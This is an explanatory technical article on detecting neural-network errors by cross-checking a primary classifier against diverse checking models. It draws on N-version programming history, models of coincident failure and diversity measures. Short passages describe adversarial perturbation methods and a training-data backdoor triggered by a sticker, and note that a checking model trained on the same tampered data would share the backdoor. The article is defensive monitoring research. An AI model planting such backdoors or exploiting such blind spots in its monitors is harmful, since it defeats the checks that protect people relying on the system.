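# Diverse neural models for cross-checking: mutation, different architectures and different training data

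## Checking one neural model against another

Cross-checking is a way to catch a neural network's errors by giving a second network the same input and comparing the two answers with a simple rule. If a question has one right answer and the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the system can pause before acting. If they agree, the answer is more likely to be right, though both networks may have made the same mistake. Engineers used this method for ordinary software in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants well before anyone tried it on modern neural networks.

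### A traffic-sign classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A car's traffic-sign classifier, for example, takes a camera image of a sign and returns one label, such as "speed limit 20" or "stop". The image is stored as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neural classifier computes one score per class from these numbers, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

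The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs on the way to those scores. Even a small image classifier has millions of them. The architecture specifies how many layers of arithmetic the network has and which results feed into which later steps. The training data are example images with their labels. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the network's answers fit the examples. Two engineers who use the same architecture and images but different random starting weights will end up with different models, although the models may behave much alike.

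Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The classifier divides this space into regions, and a decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet, such as the region labelled "20" and the region labelled "70". The weights determine where the boundaries lie, so two models with different weights have their boundaries in slightly different places. An image that falls between the two boundaries gets a different label from each model, and comparing labels can flag only such images.

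In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three such classifiers separately on the same images from GTSRB, a public collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The architectures were AlexNet (from 2012), VGG16 (2014) and EfficientNetB0 (2019), all small by present standards. AlexNet labelled 94.17% of the 6,315 test images correctly, VGG16 97.37% and EfficientNetB0 98.13%.

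### The disagreement detector

The primary model is the one whose answer the system would use. A checking model is another model that does the same task on the same input. A disagreement detector is the rule that raises an alarm when the models' answers differ.

The strict form of the rule compares only the labels. A graded form adds up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each class and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The total is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 2 when each model puts all its probability on a different class. A lower threshold catches more errors but also interrupts the system more often.

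Suppose the sign reads "20". A comparison of labels then has five possible outcomes:

| Primary model | Checking model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | No alarm, right answer |
| 20 | 70 | False alarm |
| 70 | 20 | Alarm, error caught |
| 70 | 30 | Alarm, error caught, though both models are wrong |
| 70 | 70 | Miss |

In the last two rows, both models are wrong on the same input, which is called a coincident failure. If they misread the sign in different ways, their disagreement still raises an alarm. Only the last row is a miss, where both give the same wrong answer and there is no alarm.

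The accuracies of the two models do not determine how many errors the detector misses. The accuracies that Gao and colleagues report imply about 118 wrong answers from EfficientNetB0, the primary model, and 166 from VGG16, the checking model. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 3 images, and the detector would catch nearly all of the 118. With the same accuracies, the detector would catch none of them if VGG16 gave the same wrong label as EfficientNetB0 every time.

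False alarms fall from about 163 in the first case to 48 in the second. Even when the errors are unrelated, more than half of the alarms are raised on correct answers. This is normal when a fallible model checks for rare errors, and it matters for what the system does after an alarm.

### Voting, averaging and confidence scores

Majority voting takes three or more models and picks the label that more than half of them give, so a two-to-one split produces an answer and no alarm. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes a car with five decision modules, four of which take an object on the road for a plastic bag while the fifth takes it for a person. The vote lets the car drive on. The fifth module is mistaken in this example, but the result would be the same if it were right. A disagreement detector would raise an alarm in both cases.

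Voting is also limited because it cannot recover an answer that none of the models gave. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) describe this limit with two quantities. For a classifier, coverage is the share of inputs that at least one model gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. They extend both to object detectors, which must find and label several objects in one image, and argue that the reliability of any voting system lies between certainty and coverage. A disagreement detector is slightly less limited, because it can flag an input that every model gets wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ.

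Averaging an ensemble (a group of models for the same task) means adding up the probabilities that the models assign to each class and picking the class with the highest total. This is meant to improve accuracy, and in the traffic-sign tests it reached 98.32%, against 98.13% for the best single model, or about a dozen more images classified correctly. Majority voting did worse than the best single model, at 97.88%. Two weaker models can outvote a better one, and the system also used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate of the three, whenever all three disagreed.

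Averaging the two models' probabilities hides their disagreement. For example, the primary model might give "20" a probability of 60% and "70" 40%, while the checking model gives "20" 10% and "70" 90%. The average favours "70" at 65%, which looks like the output of a single, mildly uncertain model.

A confidence score does not require a second model. It is usually the highest probability in the softmax output, and many vision systems accept an answer automatically when the score is high and abstain when it is low. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) explains that such systems accept the model's high-confidence errors without warning. The score comes from the same weights that produced the error. A checking model has different weights, but it must also run on every input, whereas the confidence score requires no extra run. The main reason to cross-check is therefore to catch errors that the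 primary model makes confidently.

### Mistakes, adversarial inputs and backdoors

Some errors are ordinary mistakes that happen because a sign is dirty, the light is poor, or two signs look alike. Gao and colleagues found that their models often mistook "speed limit 20" for "speed limit 70", which could make a car speed, and "school crossing" for "cycles crossing", which is fairly harmless because both signs mean the driver should watch out. They graded every possible confusion by its danger. On the test images, AlexNet made 45 errors of the most dangerous grade and EfficientNetB0 made 17. A plain disagreement detector treats all confusions alike, but a defender could limit the alarm to pairs of labels that would make the car act differently.

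An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards an error, then shifts every pixel a little in that direction. The Fast Gradient Sign Method does this in a single step. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps, recalculating the directions after each one and keeping the total change under the same limit.

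In the traffic-sign tests, the single-step attack lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 98.16% to 97.32%. Ten smaller steps lowered it to 55.47%, and lowered AlexNet's to 46.90%. An attacker usually works out the changes on one model, so a checking model with a different decision boundary may still classify the sign correctly. But it may also fail in the same way. Researchers call it transfer when an attack succeeds on a model it wasn't designed for.

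A backdoored input exploits tampering done during training. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data, labeled "speed limit 120". The model learns to read ordinary signs correctly, but it also learns that the yellow square means "120". Routine tests miss the backdoor because no test image contains the square. Anyone can then trigger the error on the road by putting a yellow square sticker on a stop sign.

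A checking model without the backdoor would still output "stop", and the disagreement would raise an alarm. A checking model trained on the same tampered pictures would probably output "120" too, so a model that catches ordinary mistakes can still be useless against a backdoor.

### What can follow an alarm

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but not which model is at fault. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, explains that the same is true of pairs of ordinary programs. Comparing two versions can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle it, so the system must either shut down safely or start a separate recovery procedure.

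A neural classifier has much the same options. It can reject the input and give no label, or pass the case to a person. *WisdomNet* (2026), which presents a classifier that learns when to decline, uses the single label "reject" for both. A machine that cannot wait for a person needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down and keeping to the last speed limit both models agreed on.

The main drawback of all these methods is false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tested some monitors that raised so many false alarms that the driving functions could no longer use the perception system's output. With such a monitor, the driver must keep taking over. An office that sorts scanned photographs can tolerate many doubtful cases because a clerk can review them the next morning. A car can't wait for such a review, so its designers have to accept more missed errors in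 exchange for fewer interruptions, or find a better checking model.

### N-version programming

The idea of checking one computation against another is older than electronic computers. In 1834 the science writer Dionysius Lardner recommended that people working separately carry out the same computation, preferably by different methods. Three years later Charles Babbage, the designer of mechanical calculating engines, overstated what agreement can show when he wrote that one could be quite secure of a result if two differently arranged calculations agreed on it.

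The modern form comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, where Avizienis began work on it in 1975. Builders of reliable hardware already ran several copies of a circuit side by side, which protects well against random physical faults because a worn part in one copy doesn't affect the others. Copying a program doesn't protect against bugs, because every copy contains the same ones. In a 1977 paper, Avizienis and Liming Chen therefore proposed N-version programming, in which two or more teams write programs from the same specification without contact with each other, and a supervising program compares the outputs.

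The method rests on what they called a fundamental conjecture, that independent programming efforts would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". Avizienis later added a second conjecture, which matters even more for a disagreement detector. Even if two teams introduce related faults, the differences between their programs may keep the wrong outputs from being similar. In the traffic-sign example, the two models might then output 70 and 30, which the detector would flag as a disagreement, instead of both outputting 70.

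Much of the method consists of keeping the teams apart. Avizienis used the term "fault leaks" for the channels through which one mistake can reach several programs, such as a casual conversation, a flaw in a shared manual or a faulty compiler that everyone uses. Teams could not communicate directly, and a coordinating group answered their questions in writing. The specification was the weak point, because an error or ambiguity in it could mislead every team. For neural models, the close counterpart is shared training data. A mislabelled sign in a popular public dataset reaches every model trained on it, even if the models' developers work separately.

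Airbus aircraft use a disagreement detector of this type. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, describe flight-control computers with two channels that run different software. The command channel moves the control surfaces, and the monitoring channel checks it. If their results diverge significantly, the computer cuts its own outputs and a standby computer takes over almost at once. The aircraft also carry two different types of flight-control computer. On one A320 flight, an air-conditioning failure let the temperature rise, and both computers of one type dropped out. The engineers cite this incident as a vindication of having the second type.

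They also report that as the number of component suppliers shrank, two design teams choosing parts independently became more and more likely to choose the same ones. Airbus responded by having the teams agree to use different parts, instead of relying on independent choices to differ.

A defender can obtain a neural checking model in three main ways. The first is to alter some of the weights or neurons in a copy of the primary model, usually without new training. The altered copy is called a mutant. The second is to train a model with a different architecture or training method, and the third is to train one on different data.

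Mutation, different architectures and different training data require very different amounts of resources, and there is no reason to expect them to catch the same errors. All three depend on the hope behind the 1977 conjecture, that systems built differently will fail on different inputs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see clear evidence that, for ordinary software, several diverse versions bring some gain in reliability over a single one. The size of the gain depends on how often the versions fail together.

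## Why separate models fail on the same inputs

Two rates describe how well a disagreement detector works. Call the primary model f and the checking model g. The miss rate is the chance that g gives the same label as f when f is wrong. The false-alarm rate is the chance that g gives a different label when f is right. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given that":

miss rate = P(g = f | f wrong)

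false-alarm rate = P(g ≠ f | f right)

The miss rate is a share of f's errors, and the false-alarm rate is a share of f's correct answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has ten classes and each model is wrong on 5% of inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, model f gets 500 wrong.

If the errors are independent, g is also wrong on 5% of the 500 inputs that f gets wrong. If wrong answers also spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, g picks the same wrong label as f in one ninth of those cases. The miss rate is then 5% divided by 9, or about 0.6%. On the 9,500 inputs that f gets right, g is wrong 5% of the time, and each of those errors is a false alarm.

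Now suppose that the two models fail together on 3% of inputs and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They then fail together on 300 inputs and give the same wrong answer on 180, or 36% of f's errors. Only 200 of g's 500 errors now fall on inputs that f gets right, so the false-alarm rate drops to 2.1%.

| Out of 10,000 inputs | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 25 | 300 |
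| Misses | 3 | 180 |
| Errors caught | 497 | 320 |
| False alarms | 475 | 200 |
| Miss rate | 0.6% | 36% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 2.1% |

Separating the models' errors cuts misses but adds false alarms, because g makes a fixed number of errors and separation moves some of them from inputs that f gets wrong to inputs that f gets right. An error by g may cause a miss when f is also wrong, but always causes a false alarm when f is right. In this example the independent pair catches 177 more errors and raises 275 more false alarms, so it is the better pair if a miss is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

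The general formulas need four quantities. Let e_f and e_g be the models' error rates, c the share of all inputs on which both are wrong, and s the share of those coincident failures on which they give the same wrong label. Then:

miss rate = s × c / e_f

false-alarm rate = (e_g − c) / (1 − e_f)

A smaller c lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, while a smaller s lowers the miss rate without affecting false alarms. If the two models still fail together on 3% of inputs but give the same wrong label on only 30% of those, misses fall from 180 to 90 and false alarms stay at 200.

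Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across the labels. A dirty "20" sign looks like "70" or "30", not "stop". If each model picks at random between two plausible wrong labels, s is 50%, far above the 11% for nine equally likely labels. In a task with only two classes, s is always 100% because there is only one wrong label.

### Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty

If failures were independent, c in the example would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. The real figure is usually higher, even when the teams that write two programs have no contact. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that this happens because some inputs are harder than others.

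Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program from a given specification as a random draw from all the programs that a team might write, some more likely than others. They define θ(x) (theta) as the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. θ is near 0 for an easy input and near 1 for an input that nearly every team gets wrong.

Draw two programs separately. For one particular input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because neither draw affects the other. To get the chance that both fail on an input that the system actually meets, take the average of θ² over those inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. With E for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how widely θ varies from input to input:

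P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so E[θ]² is the probability that two programs would both fail on an input if they failed independently. The variance adds to that probability. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin shows tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Overall, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails on 26% of tosses (the average of 16% and 36%) rather than the 25% expected if their results were independent. The coins don't influence each other, and the difference arises only because they share the same condition.

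The effect becomes serious when inputs differ more in difficulty. Suppose that θ is 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 0 everywhere else. A single program then fails on 5% of inputs. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard tenth, or 2.5% of all inputs, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. If one program has failed, the input must belong to the hard tenth, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

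The same 5% average can hide very different amounts of overlap:

| How difficulty varies | Both fail | Chance that one fails if the other has |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.05 on every input | 0.25% | 5% |
| θ = 0.5 on a tenth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 2.5% | 50% |
| θ = 1 on a twentieth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 5% | 100% |

In the bottom row, every program fails on the same inputs, so adding even a hundred versions would not help unless their wrong answers differed. In the middle row, when programs that fail together give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the detector has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%.

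Even highly accurate models can fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs, in which a randomly drawn program fails 0.58% of the time. Two randomly drawn programs fail together 0.37% of the time, over a hundred times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent, because the few failures are concentrated on the same rare inputs.

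Adding versions also helps less than one might expect. Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution of difficulty that they considered realistic, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. A majority vote needed seventeen versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula gives five. On inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, extra voters make a wrong majority more likely. A disagreement detector avoids this weakness if it raises an alarm whenever any checking model differs from the primary one. Adding a checking model can then only reduce misses, though it may add false alarms.

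### Littlewood and Miller's two methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same collection. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team must use method A and another method B (a different programming language, say, or a different way of testing), each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The chance that a program from each fails on the same input becomes:

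P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose again that half of A's programs fail on a particular tenth of inputs and none fail elsewhere, and that the same holds for B with a tenth of its own. If the two tenths are the same inputs, both programs fail on 2.5% of all inputs, as before. If the two tenths share half their inputs, both fail on 1.25%, which is five times the 0.25% expected if failures were independent. The rate falls to 0.25% when the two tenths share only a tenth of their inputs, and to zero when they share none.

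Negative covariance is much easier to show possible than to find. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from data on real programs and got a positive value in one case and a negative value in another. The negative value came from an experiment with planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They expect the difficulty functions of two methods to differ in practice but still rise and fall together.

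Even then, a mixed pair's chance of failing together can never exceed the average of the chances for two A programs and for two B programs, because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. But it can exceed the chance for two A programs if B is a worse method, so a poor checking model is a bad choice however different it is. Suppose that B's programs fail with probability 0.6 on A's hard tenth of inputs and 0.9 on another tenth. The methods look very diverse, because most of B's failures are on inputs that A always gets right. Yet an A program and a B program fail together on 3% of inputs, against 2.5% for two A programs. With the A program as the primary one, the false-alarm rate would also rise from 2.6% to about 12.6%, because B is wrong on 15% of inputs.

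### Seeds, data and architectures

Applying these models to neural networks requires deciding what counts as a method. The natural choice is everything the engineer fixes before training, such as the architecture, the images, their labels and the training procedure. Only the random seed then varies, a number that sets the starting weights and usually the order of the images in training. Two networks that differ only in their seeds are two draws from one method, and θ(x) is the share of seeds whose trained network gets x wrong.

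Eckhardt and Lee's formula fits neural networks better than programs in one respect. Programming teams can pass mistakes to each other, whereas random seeds are independent draws, so the formula holds exactly for the average pair of seeds. Engineers can also estimate θ for any image by training twenty models and counting how many get it wrong. Littlewood and colleagues considered this unrealistic for software because it would require many separately written programs.

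Models trained by one method from different seeds will, on average, fail together at least as often as independent models would. How much a second seed helps depends on the cause of the error. An image near a decision boundary may be classified correctly with half of the seeds and wrongly with the rest, so a second model has a fair chance of catching the error. If the training set contains a whole group of mislabelled signs, nearly every model will learn the wrong label, and changing the seed will barely help.

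Training a model on different data or with a different architecture counts as a second method, so the covariance replaces the variance. How far the covariance is below the variance for a single method depends on what the two methods share, such as mislabelled images. Even two models trained on different photographs may both fail on signs that are too small to read at the camera's resolution. The covariance is therefore probably positive but smaller than the variance, and only measurements on real models can show how much smaller. Neither formula applies to a mutant, because it starts with the primary model's errors instead of being a separate draw.

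Both formulas describe averages over many possible pairs, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs can fail on entirely different inputs even if the method that produced them has no tendency to produce such pairs, just as a fair coin can land heads twice in a row. A defender has one f and one g, and needs to know how often those two fail together.

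Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates critical software must reach. Independence is much easier to assess for classifiers with a 5% error rate. If f and g fail together on 300 of 10,000 labelled test images, their estimated joint failure rate is 3%, with a sampling error of only about a third of a percentage point. Several indices of diversity can be calculated from such counts.

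However, the result applies only to inputs that resemble the test images. The formulas weight each input by how often the system receives it, and these weights change if the car drives into a region with more snow. An attacker changes them far more by finding inputs on which both models fail and sending only those.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote their own version of the same program. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

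The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped clear of ambiguities. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and they emailed their questions so that nobody would accidentally give a hint in conversation. Each student received fifteen worked cases for debugging. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program so that the test wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

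Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. Each case produced 241 results, most of them intermediate steps, and a program failed a case if it crashed or got any of the 241 wrong. They estimated that the million cases represented about twenty years of use.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 126 if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because the tenfold excess was far too large to be chance.

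Sharing a campus did not explain the overlap. One of the Virginia programs, number 8, failed on 323 cases, and number 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. With number 8 as the primary program and number 20 as the checking program, a comparison could catch number 8's errors only when the two wrong outputs differed. Yet number 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 cases, and no Virginia program failed on any of them. Numbers 20 and 24 were both right more than 99.9% of the time, so their accuracy did not indicate which would make the better check.

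The faults were often subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. That oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. Knight and Leveson didn't blame either mistake on the specification.

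When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, as one would expect if Eckhardt and Lee are right about difficulty. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the ones that many people make. Debugging could then make programs both more accurate and more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets out to model this trade-off.

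### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. Avizienis criticized its "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and others in the group said that the programs were tested too little and the task was too small. They pointed to their own later experiment at UCLA, where six teams followed stricter rules. Only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before acceptance.

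Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the UCLA group had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. The difference matters because dissimilar faults can make programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, some coincident failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. They also reported that a NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, had since tested twenty programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence.

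Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. Their critics' method may well have produced fewer shared faults, but the critics did not test the disputed claim statistically. The case for counting failures is even clearer for neural networks, because researchers usually cannot identify a faulty weight and check whether another model has the same one.

The critics had a stronger point about what counts as a failure. One of them, Mark Joseph, argued that an N-version system fails only if several versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson counted every case where several versions failed, whether or not their outputs matched. They replied that if giving no answer were acceptable, one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

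That reply is right for a system that must keep working. Eckhardt and Lee also counted all coincident failures, because they had in mind critical functions with no safe state to fall back on. Joseph's definition is a better fit for a car that can slow down safely, since two different wrong answers raise an alarm. The 1,255 cases therefore include some that a disagreement detector would have caught. A version of the point about aborting still holds. A detector that raises an alarm on every input has no misses but is useless, so a low miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

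### Hatton's reply

Several versions may still be worth having even if their failures are dependent. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three versions of ordinary quality with a majority vote can be more reliable than a single excellent version that costs as much to develop as all three (recounted in Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000, *N-version design Versus one Good Version*).

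The Knight–Leveson data partly support him. On average, a single program failed on about 698 cases in a million. Across all possible groups of three programs, a majority failed on an average of about 37, or 19 times fewer. If failures had been independent, voting would have reduced them by a factor of roughly 600, so dependence removed most of the theoretical gain but still left a large one. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI and found both an excess of coincident failures and a benefit from voting.

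Reliability again varied widely around the average. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a buyer who happened to pick the best program would have gained nothing by adding two worse ones.

Hatton argued that the advantage of several versions grows as the versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson data one at a time. The gain from voting first fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose unevenly, reaching 92 with fifteen programs removed. This broadly agrees with Hatton's claim.

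The NASA data suggested the opposite. Researchers had run those programs under six simulated conditions, some with failed sensors. Where single programs failed on 0.64% of cases, the vote was 64 times better, but where they failed on only 0.004%, it was about twice as good. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was meant to answer this question, and conclude that dependence can rise or fall as versions improve.

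In Eckhardt and Lee's model, better development can shrink the overlap by removing failures on the inputs that every team finds hard. If it mainly removes the mistakes peculiar to one program, shared failures make up a growing part of those that remain. Either could happen with neural networks, so a defender who replaces f and g with more accurate models has to measure their coincident failures again.

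## Measures of diversity and what they predict

Researchers have dozens of formulas for measuring how diverse a set of models is. Most come from work on ensembles, which aims to make the models' combined average or vote more accurate. A defender who builds a disagreement detector cares about its miss rate and false-alarm rate, and a pair of models can score as more diverse than another pair by the usual formulas and still do worse on both.

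Two invented pairs of models show how this happens. In both pairs, the primary model f and the checking model g are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and their labels differ on 16%. In pair 1, both models are wrong on 4% of inputs and always give different wrong answers on those inputs. In pair 2, both are wrong on only 2%, but they always give the same wrong answer there.

| Out of 1,000 inputs | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
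|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 820 |
| Only f right (false alarm) | 60 | 80 |
| Only g right (error caught) | 60 | 80 |
| Both wrong, different answers (error caught) | 40 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer (miss) | 0 | 20 |

Pair 1 is the better detector. It catches all 100 of f's errors and raises false alarms on 60 of f's 900 correct answers, or 6.7%. Pair 2 misses 20 of the 100 errors and has a false-alarm rate of 8.9%.

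### Raw disagreement and error inconsistency

The raw disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two labels differ. In the earlier notation, where c is the rate of coincident failures and s the share of them with matching answers:

raw disagreement = P(g ≠ f) = e_f + e_g − (1 + s) × c

The disagreement rate is 16% for both pairs. A defender can calculate it without knowing any correct answers, so they can track it while the system is in use. At least one model is wrong whenever the labels differ, so the two error rates add up to at least 16%. But the disagreement rate is the same whether the alarms fall on f's errors or on its correct answers.

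Error inconsistency is the share of inputs on which exactly one model is right:

error inconsistency = e_f + e_g − 2c

This measure is 12% for pair 1 and 16% for pair 2. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, chose it because they were studying averages of two models. The average may be right when exactly one model is right, but it is seldom right when both are wrong.

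For error detection, error inconsistency has two defects. It leaves out the 40 errors that pair 1 catches when both models are wrong but give different answers. When the models are equally accurate, exactly half of the inputs it counts are false alarms, so false alarms always increase with error inconsistency.

### Correcting for accuracy

Both measures depend heavily on the models' accuracy. Two models with 1% error can have an error inconsistency of at most 2%, while two with 10% error can reach 20%. Pairs of less accurate models therefore tend to look more diverse. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two models that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of inputs. For two independent models with 50% accuracy, the figure is 50%.

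One remedy is to compare only models of similar accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues kept most of their comparisons to models that were right on 74% to 78% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this with Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's answers. They called the result error consistency:

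p_obs = share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong

p_exp = (1 − e_f) × (1 − e_g) + e_f × e_g

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_exp is the value p_obs would have if the errors were independent. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means the models are wrong on exactly the same inputs. In the example, p_exp is 81% + 1% = 82%. Pair 1 has a p_obs of 88%, so its κ is 6/18, or 0.33. Pair 2 has a p_obs of 84% and a κ of 2/18, or 0.11.

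Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for models of equal accuracy. If g is right or wrong exactly as f is on some share of inputs, and is right or wrong independently of f on the rest, then κ is the share it copies. That share is a third for pair 1 and a ninth for pair 2.

This makes it easy to work out what κ predicts for a detector. If both models have error rate e:

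false-alarm rate = e × (1 − κ)

miss rate = s × (e + κ × (1 − e))

The false-alarm rate depends only on κ and the accuracy. The miss rate also depends on s, which κ does not capture, because κ counts two wrong answers as agreement whether or not they match. With a κ of 0.33, the miss rate can range from 0% to 40%. So error inconsistency and error consistency both rank pair 2 as more diverse, although it misses more errors and raises more false alarms.

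Older measures have the same limitation. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) lists several that use only whether each model is right or wrong. One is the Q statistic, (ad − bc′) / (ad + bc′). Here a is the number of inputs both models get right, d is the number both get wrong, and b and c′ are the numbers that only one or only the other gets right. Q is 0 when the models' errors are independent and higher when they tend to fail on the same inputs. It is 0.81 for pair 1 and 0.44 for pair 2.

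κ is not entirely free of accuracy either. Klein and colleagues warn that it cannot be high when the two accuracies differ much. Suppose f is wrong on 5% of inputs, and g is wrong on all of those and on another 10%. The models share every one of f's errors, yet κ is only 0.46. If the wrong answers also match, the detector catches nothing.

### Agreement on wrong answers

κ leaves out s, which is 0% for pair 1 and 100% for pair 2. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes a version of s corrected for chance, called misclassification agreement. It is Cohen's kappa calculated from the predicted labels, using only inputs that both models get wrong. If the wrong answers in the example are spread evenly over ten classes, pair 1 scores −0.11 and pair 2 scores 1, so the measure ranks the pairs correctly.

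However, misclassification agreement does not measure how often the models fail together. A pair that fails together on one input in a million, always in the same way, would also score 1. The correction for chance is also unhelpful. Suppose that, on the signs both models misread, each answers "70" nine times in ten and "30" otherwise, independently of the other. Their answers match 82% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so the corrected score is 0. The detector still misses 82% of the coincident failures, and the consequences for the car are the same whether or not the matches are due to chance. A defender should therefore use s without the correction, together with c.

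### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that distinguishes between two models giving the same wrong answer and giving different wrong answers. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities, because labels alone can exaggerate a difference. If one model gives two classes 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their labels differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. The paper uses CAPA to show that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

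CAPA has the same form as κ with new versions of both terms. For a classifier with K classes, let p_f(k) be the probability that f gives class k on an input, and let p̄_f be the average probability that f gives the right class. Then:

p_obs = average over inputs of Σ p_f(k) × p_g(k), summed over all classes k

p_exp = p̄_f × p̄_g + (1 − p̄_f) × (1 − p̄_g) / (K − 1)

CAPA = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

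The new p_obs is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Dividing by K − 1 assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes. Two models that both misread a dirty "20" as "70" therefore count as more alike than chance would predict, as a defender would want.

If only labels are available, each model's chosen label gets a probability of 1. With ten classes, p_obs is then 84% and p_exp 81.1% for both pairs, so both have a CAPA of 0.15. They have to tie because, without probabilities, p_obs is 1 minus the raw disagreement rate and p_exp depends only on the accuracies and the number of classes, all of which are the same for both pairs. CAPA counts pair 2's matching errors as agreement, but it adds them to the inputs that both models get right, and pair 1 has 20 more of those.

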